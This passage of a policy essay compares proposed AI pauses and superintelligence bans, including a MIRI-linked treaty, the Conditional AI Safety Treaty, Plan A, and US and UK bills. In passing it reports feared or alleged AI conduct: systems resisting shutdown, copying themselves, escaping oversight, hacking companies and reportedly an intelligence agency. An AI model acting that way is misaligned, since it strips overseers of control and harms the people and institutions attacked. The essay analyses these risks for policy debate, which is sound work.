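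### Three treaties

The strictest draft comes from Scher and colleagues at MIRI. It would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of PauseAI's limit, and put runs between 10^22 and 10^24 under official approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. At a third of full speed, they would take

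$$\frac{10^{24}}{16 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \times 10^{15}} \approx 1.9 \times 10^{8} \text{ seconds},$$

or about six years, to reach the upper limit, but only three weeks to reach the lower one. The cap on chips would therefore make a forbidden run on one small cluster impractical, while inspectors would need other ways to find the smaller runs.

Scher and colleagues want the halt mainly because they fear misaligned AI. They also mention unemployment, war, terrorism and oppression, but think humanity would probably survive those. They argue that a halt would help with these dangers too, so people who aren't worried about misalignment may still support one. This is less true of the halt they propose than of a halt in general, because its details follow from their fear of misalignment. They concede that a ban is not usually the best way to deal with a dangerous technology, but make an exception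 for superintelligence because they consider it uniquely dangerous. Someone who supports a halt out of concern about unemployment can't rely on that exception, and might question the need to inspect 17 chips.

Their draft depends more on the second premise than on the first. They think AI that does its own research might become far superhuman in "months or a few years", and a few years is not a fast takeoff. But they insist that the halt cover every country, which is essential only if a single country outside it could cause a catastrophe.

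The Conditional AI Safety Treaty of March 2025 would let development continue until an audit finds a problem. The Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!* sets out the main terms. Government AI safety institutes with inside access would audit any model above a compute threshold during its development. If they found an unacceptable risk of loss of control or misuse, the country concerned would have to make the developer pause. The United States and China would both have to join. Unlike ControlAI's proposal, the treaty has no exemption for an international laboratory.

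This treaty works best if AI takeoff is slow. If the institutes audit a model every four weeks and its capability doubles once a year, it improves by about 5% between audits. If its capability doubles every week, it becomes 16 times as capable between audits, and the auditors may find the danger too late to pause. The Existential Risk Observatory treats a fast takeoff as one possibility among several. It also considers a scenario where aligned AI helps defend against misaligned AI and no system gains a monopoly, and notes that hardly anyone has studied whether this defence would succeed.

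The weak point is the word "unacceptable", because without an agreed number, an institute under pressure from its government could find almost any risk acceptable. The treaty's drafters suggest that developers could have to prove that risks stay below a stated level, as nuclear operators do. The US nuclear regulator's goal for new reactors is less than one chance in 10,000 per year of damage to the core. Engineers can estimate that chance from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but no institute has comparable data on how often AI systems escape control.

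The third proposal is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues. Kokotajlo explains its four principles in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). Governments should buy time by preventing runaway intelligence explosions. Companies should publish almost everything about how they train AI. Other companies and countries should be able to catch up with the leaders. The slowdown should also be reversible, so if the deal collapsed, governments would destroy the data centres built since it began.

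Kokotajlo accepts the first premise more firmly than either campaign does in its recent texts. His median date for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. The reversibility argument makes little sense without that premise. He worries that countries would resume the race with ten or even 100 times as much computing power, and that AI would then improve even faster than if they had never stopped. If AI progress stayed slow even with that much hardware, destroying it would be a very expensive precaution.

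Kokotajlo gives separate reasons for transparency and wide access. He wants the public to know what values a company puts into its AI, and he doesn't want a few chief executives or one president to control all the most capable systems. He points out that nuclear weapons are of little use to a president against domestic opponents, whereas superintelligence would help in any political struggle. To use it that way, a leader would need an advantage only over their own citizens, which is much less than an advantage over the world. Under Plan A, governments can make the second premise false by letting rivals catch up, whereas ControlAI's joint laboratory would keep everyone else behind.

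| | Scher and colleagues | Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a halt | Any training run above 10^24 FLOP, from the start | Safety institutes find a model's risk unacceptable | AI research is close to running away; later, AI outperforms top experts |
| How long it lasts | Until superintelligence is safe, potentially decades | As long as the risk remains unacceptable | Superintelligence arrives in 2040, or later if alignment remains unsolved |
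| Who has to join | The US and China first, then every country | At least the US and China | The US and China first, then countries with major AI programmes or parts of the chip supply chain |
| Without a fast takeoff | Weakened: governments could wait for more evidence | Works better: audits can keep up | The ban on runaway research and the plan to destroy data centres lose most of their purpose |
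| Without a decisive advantage | Weakened: a few outsiders would be tolerable | Little change | Wide access still prevents abuses of power at home |

Plan A isn't much of a slowdown by ordinary standards. In the scenario, governments cap economic growth at one doubling a year, and by 2036 or 2037 only 8% of Americans still have jobs, while a citizens' dividend supports the rest. People who want a pause to protect jobs would strongly object to it. Kokotajlo's team gives something like Plan A a 5–20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it does.

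Kokotajlo now also thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, because Chinese developers mostly build on American progress. PauseAI rejects a unilateral pause. Scher and colleagues estimate that China would catch up within about six months, but its progress may slow after that because it would no longer have American advances to build on.

LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* proposes that China ban recursive self-improvement and that the United States, in return, let it buy computer chips on equal terms. The trade makes sense if the main danger is automated AI research accelerating out of control. But if human researchers with enough chips could also build a dangerous superintelligence, the deal might lead to one sooner. Scher and colleagues, who worry about both routes, would restrict the chips as well as the research.

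### The two halves of the American definition

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and unveiled it on 23 September. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place. A person who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company would face the "corporate death penalty".

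An AI system would count as superintelligent if it met either half of the definition:

1. It matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or someone could easily modify it to do so.
2. It has sufficient capabilities to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

Only the second half of the definition resembles a decisive strategic advantage. It is looser than Bostrom's version because it doesn't require any one system to dominate the world, and several could hold the power together. Someone who thinks no AI could ever disempower humanity can accept this half, because they would expect only the first half to apply to any AI.

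The first half, which has nothing to do with takeovers, may already cover systems on sale because it doesn't specify which people the AI has to match. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, while people without special training score about 35%. If "human performance" means that of an ordinary person and 57 subjects are a broad range, GPT-4 was already a superintelligence in 2023. If it means that of the best expert in each field, today's models still fall short in many fields. The words "easily modified" extend the rule to more systems, since a developer can often add a missing skill with a little extra training or better software around the model.

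The new agency would have to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, which under a broad reading of the definition could include chatbots that people use every day. Congress seems unlikely to order that, so a court or the agency would probably read the definition more narrowly. But companies can't rely on a narrower reading when they plan, especially when their managers might go to prison.

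The definition of the banned systems has also varied. The September announcement by the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, describes systems that "surpass" human intelligence. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes a system that "exceeds" human cognitive ability. An AI exactly as good as people at everything would be legal under both of these definitions but illegal under the summary's. The announcement would also ban systems with dangerous abilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, whereas the summary would have the agency supervise the removal of those abilities.

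The first half would ban AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks, which would rule out other plans to make AI safe. Plan A pauses in the mid-2030s with AI that is better than the top experts, and relies on such systems to help solve alignment. In its 2024 plan, ControlAI expected permitted AI to do most human work. Someone who doubts that a takeover would be sudden also has little reason to draw the line at human-level AI. That line would make more sense to someone who thinks human-level AI will turn into superintelligence almost at once, although Sanders and Casar don't argue this.

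Their own reasons draw much more on current events. The announcement mentions AI agents that hacked other companies, new viruses that people designed with AI, and a few "Big Tech oligarchs" with too much power. It also quotes promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop if their technology got ahead of their safeguards, and says none has taken meaningful steps to keep them. None of these reasons depends on AI improving itself. They are good reasons for a regulator, and perhaps for a pause until one exists, but weaker reasons for a permanent ban, since a well-run agency might deal with hacking and viruses without banning human-level systems.

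The bill is unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, Fortune reports, though employees of several leading AI companies have endorsed it. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that Sanders and Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser, already agree in opposing data centres.

### ControlAI's bill in Westminster

ControlAI drafted the British bill with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it on 8 September 2026 under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech proposing a new law. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, then signed a letter asking the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). ControlAI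 claims more than 125 British supporters for its campaign, so quite a few of them did not sign the letter.

The government said it would not support the bill, whose second reading was due on 13 November. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers remained open to narrower measures on national security. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* points out that private members' bills rarely become law. A bill that the government opposes has even less chance.

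In his speech, Sobel described superintelligence as "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres" that could improve itself, copy itself and resist shutdown. He presented self-improvement as something a superintelligence would do once it existed, and didn't claim that companies would use it to build one or that it would happen quickly. His argument was mainly about national sovereignty, and "take back control" was the slogan of the campaign to leave the European Union.

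ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage British security because of its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. It has no counterpart to the American bill's first half, so an AI could outperform every office worker in Britain and remain legal.

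This looks like the second premise written into law, but the verbs differ greatly in strength. An AI would need something close to a decisive advantage over one country to neutralise its army, but it might circumvent the police just by committing fraud without getting caught. A model that can break into an intelligence agency's systems, as Mythos reportedly did at the US National Security Agency, arguably meets the definition already, depending on how a judge interprets "serious damage".

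The bill's practical effect would come mostly from its rules on "precursors", the ingredients and early signs of superintelligence. Computing power is one precursor, and its largest suppliers would have to keep a register of their customers. The bill also lists four precursor skills: hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. A skill counts only if the AI can use it without meaningful human direction. Developers would have to take precautions against any "material improvement" in these skills, such as filtering training data.

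Someone who rejects both premises could still want limits on AI that hacks or designs viruses, but would find it harder to justify the bill's penalties, which are more reasonable for people who might cause human extinction. Under the bill, work designed to improve a precursor skill counts as helping to develop superintelligence. An individual could go to prison for life for this, and a company could have to pay £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is more. A security consultant could face a life sentence for training an AI to break into clients' networks by itself, even if the aim was to find and repair holes, because the work is designed to improve a precursor skill and the bill says that good intentions are no defence.

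The bill also makes ControlAI's 2024 ban on AIs improving AIs much narrower. Automated AI research would be a crime only if the AI influenced the goals, designs or methods of the work and no person had approved them before each important stage. AI could still do a lot of research under supervision, so the rule also makes sense as protection against a gradual loss of control. However, although ControlAI specifies that "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement doesn't count for the precursor skills, it doesn't repeat this for research. A company might therefore stay within the law even if an engineer approved every stage without reading anything.

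The bill's rule is broader than ControlAI's 2024 plan in one respect, because it covers the use of AI to design chips. The plan exempted chip design, an exemption that fit a concern about an intelligence explosion at software speed. The bill also treats as dangerous a slower feedback loop, in which AI designs the hardware that trains the next AI.

Two other provisions would suit people who expect a slow takeoff. If a precursor skill approached a dangerous level, the home secretary could order a developer to stop the work for up to six months, even if the developer had broken no rule, and could renew the order after a review. The government would also have to prepare emergency plans and rehearse them every six months. These provisions are a small version of the Conditional AI Safety Treaty inside a bill for a permanent ban. They would be too slow for a takeoff lasting a few days, but quite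 useful for one lasting a few years.

### Whether a law can define a danger by its result

*The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)* makes an objection that applies to parts of both bills. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of what people can.) The paper argues that a ban on whatever AI might lead to human extinction can't take effect until the harm has happened, when nobody would be left to enforce it. A vague rule also invites companies to stay just inside the letter of the law while defeating most of its purpose, as multinationals do with tax.

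The lawyer's model is nuclear arms control agreements, which use specific thresholds rather than banning "weapons that might end humanity". They count 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium as a significant quantity, and they restrict missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. An AI law could similarly name specific capabilities, such as an AI system's ability to copy itself without help or systematically deceive people.

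Both bills ban an ability rather than an outcome, so in principle they apply before any disaster. In practice, this differs little from banning the outcome. A regulator can test whether a model writes working malware, but can't directly test whether it could overthrow the government. Any finding that an AI could disempower humanity would rest on smaller tests and a lot of argument about what they imply. Prosecutors would find that ability very hard to prove beyond reasonable doubt before an AI had used it.

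ControlAI's precursors address this problem. Its bill requires the home secretary to publish the reasoning that connects each precaution to a particular danger, and to review it at least every six months. But "material improvement" depends on what a suitable expert would think, and experts can disagree about a model. Physicists know roughly how much plutonium a bomb needs, but nobody knows how good at hacking an AI has to be before it can overpower a country, or whether hacking is even the skill that matters most.

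The usual alternative is a limit on training compute, which the lawyer expects politicians to choose because it is easy to measure. A low limit that stops thousands of harmless models may be justified for someone who fears that a single training run could be fatal. Otherwise, it is better to measure dangerous skills directly, even though some of the measurements will be poor.

A campaign can leave out these details, but a law has to specify them. Americans spoke of the 1994 "assault weapons ban", for example, but its text had to set a number, and it covered magazines that held more than ten rounds. ControlAI's texts define superintelligence in several ways, and its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, also with Sobel, adds another. The amendment, to a separate bill on cyber security, would let the government shut down data centres in an emergency. It defines superintelligence as AI that can compromise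 national security, escape human oversight *and* upend international stability. An AI that could paralyse the British police but not upset the rest of the world might therefore break the law under Sobel's other proposal but not count as superintelligent under this one.

### Who signs, and why

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. According to Scher and colleagues, the ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and controlled, and the public strongly supported building it. Tens of thousands of people signed. One signatory, writing for the defence think tank RUSI, counts more than 800 prominent figures among them and gives the risk of extinction as the reason for signing. The statement's preamble also mentions people becoming economically obsolete, lost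 freedoms and national security.

The second condition, public support, does not depend on either premise. Even if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe, the ban would remain until the public wanted superintelligence. A person could sign only because they don't want to live in a world run by machines, even if the machines treated people well. PauseAI's demand for democratic control is also independent of the two premises.

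*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026), which aims to keep humans in charge of AI, drew a wider group of supporters. ControlAI and PauseAI endorsed it, as did the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the Institute for Family Studies and the Progressive Democrats of America. These groups probably don't all worry about recursive self-improvement. The actors presumably care more about who may copy their faces and voices, and the teachers about their pupils.

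In a bill from the same month, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed to stop the construction of new AI data centres. The draft from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes both the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 statement on superintelligence. But according to PC Gamer, Sanders would lift the moratorium once the government reviews AI products before release, ordinary Americans share the gains, and data centres don't raise electricity prices, harm communities or destroy the environment. Congress could meet all of these conditions without anyone having learned to align a superintelligence. During the moratorium, companies could also keep training larger models in the data centres they already have.

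People with different worries agree more easily on modest rules. In November 2026 a House of Commons committee published *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026). The committee wants Britain to use more AI, and fears that people won't if they don't trust it. It found that the law lacks, among other things, compulsory incident reports, controls on AI inside the companies, protection for whistleblowers and a "power to stop". PauseAI and ControlAI want much the same powers because they fear extinction. A committee devoted to economic growth arrived at them for a different reason, which is decent evidence that the case for them doesn't depend on either fear.

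### What polls measure

Polls usually find majorities for a pause or a ban, but their size depends on the question. In April 2023 YouGov asked more than 20,000 American adults about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. It first told them that over 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter warning of profound risks to society, and found 69% in favour and 13% against. The same month, the research group Rethink Priorities put its own question about a pause to about 2,400 Americans and found 51% in favour and 25% against. Opinion can't have moved that far in a couple of weeks, so the wording, the available answers or the samples must explain much of the gap.

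Two later polls come from organisations that wanted a ban, which affects the choice of questions and the grouping of answers even if the results are accurate. ControlAI commissioned YouGov to ask about 2,300 British adults in January 2025, and 60% supported a ban on "smarter-than-human" AI. That wording is closer to the first half of the American definition than to Sobel's bill, which would allow smarter-than-human AI as long as it couldn't threaten the state. The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025 and published the results with its statement. It reported that 64% thought superhuman AI should either never be developed or not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable. That figure combines people who would lift a ban after a few good experiments with people who would never lift it.

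Few of these questions cover people's reasons. Rethink Priorities came closest, when it asked which of several threats was most likely to cause human extinction. About 4% chose AI, far fewer than chose nuclear war or climate change. Most of the people who supported a pause in that survey therefore didn't consider AI the greatest extinction threat, though they could still have worried about it a great deal, and opinions may have changed since 2023. More recently, Fortune reports a poll in which Americans had grown more concerned about AI's effects on the environment.

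People's reasons for supporting a pause determine what they will accept instead. Suppose 60 of 100 voters support a pause on training. Of these, 20 fear losing control of AI, 25 fear for their jobs and 15 are angry about their electricity bills. The government then introduces generous unemployment insurance and makes data centres pay for their own power stations. If that satisfies the last two groups, support falls to 20, even though AI is no easier to control.

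The government could also grant the pause and still disappoint most of its supporters. Companies would keep replacing office workers with the models they already have, and existing data centres would use as much electricity as before, so 40 of the 60 voters would get very little of what they wanted.
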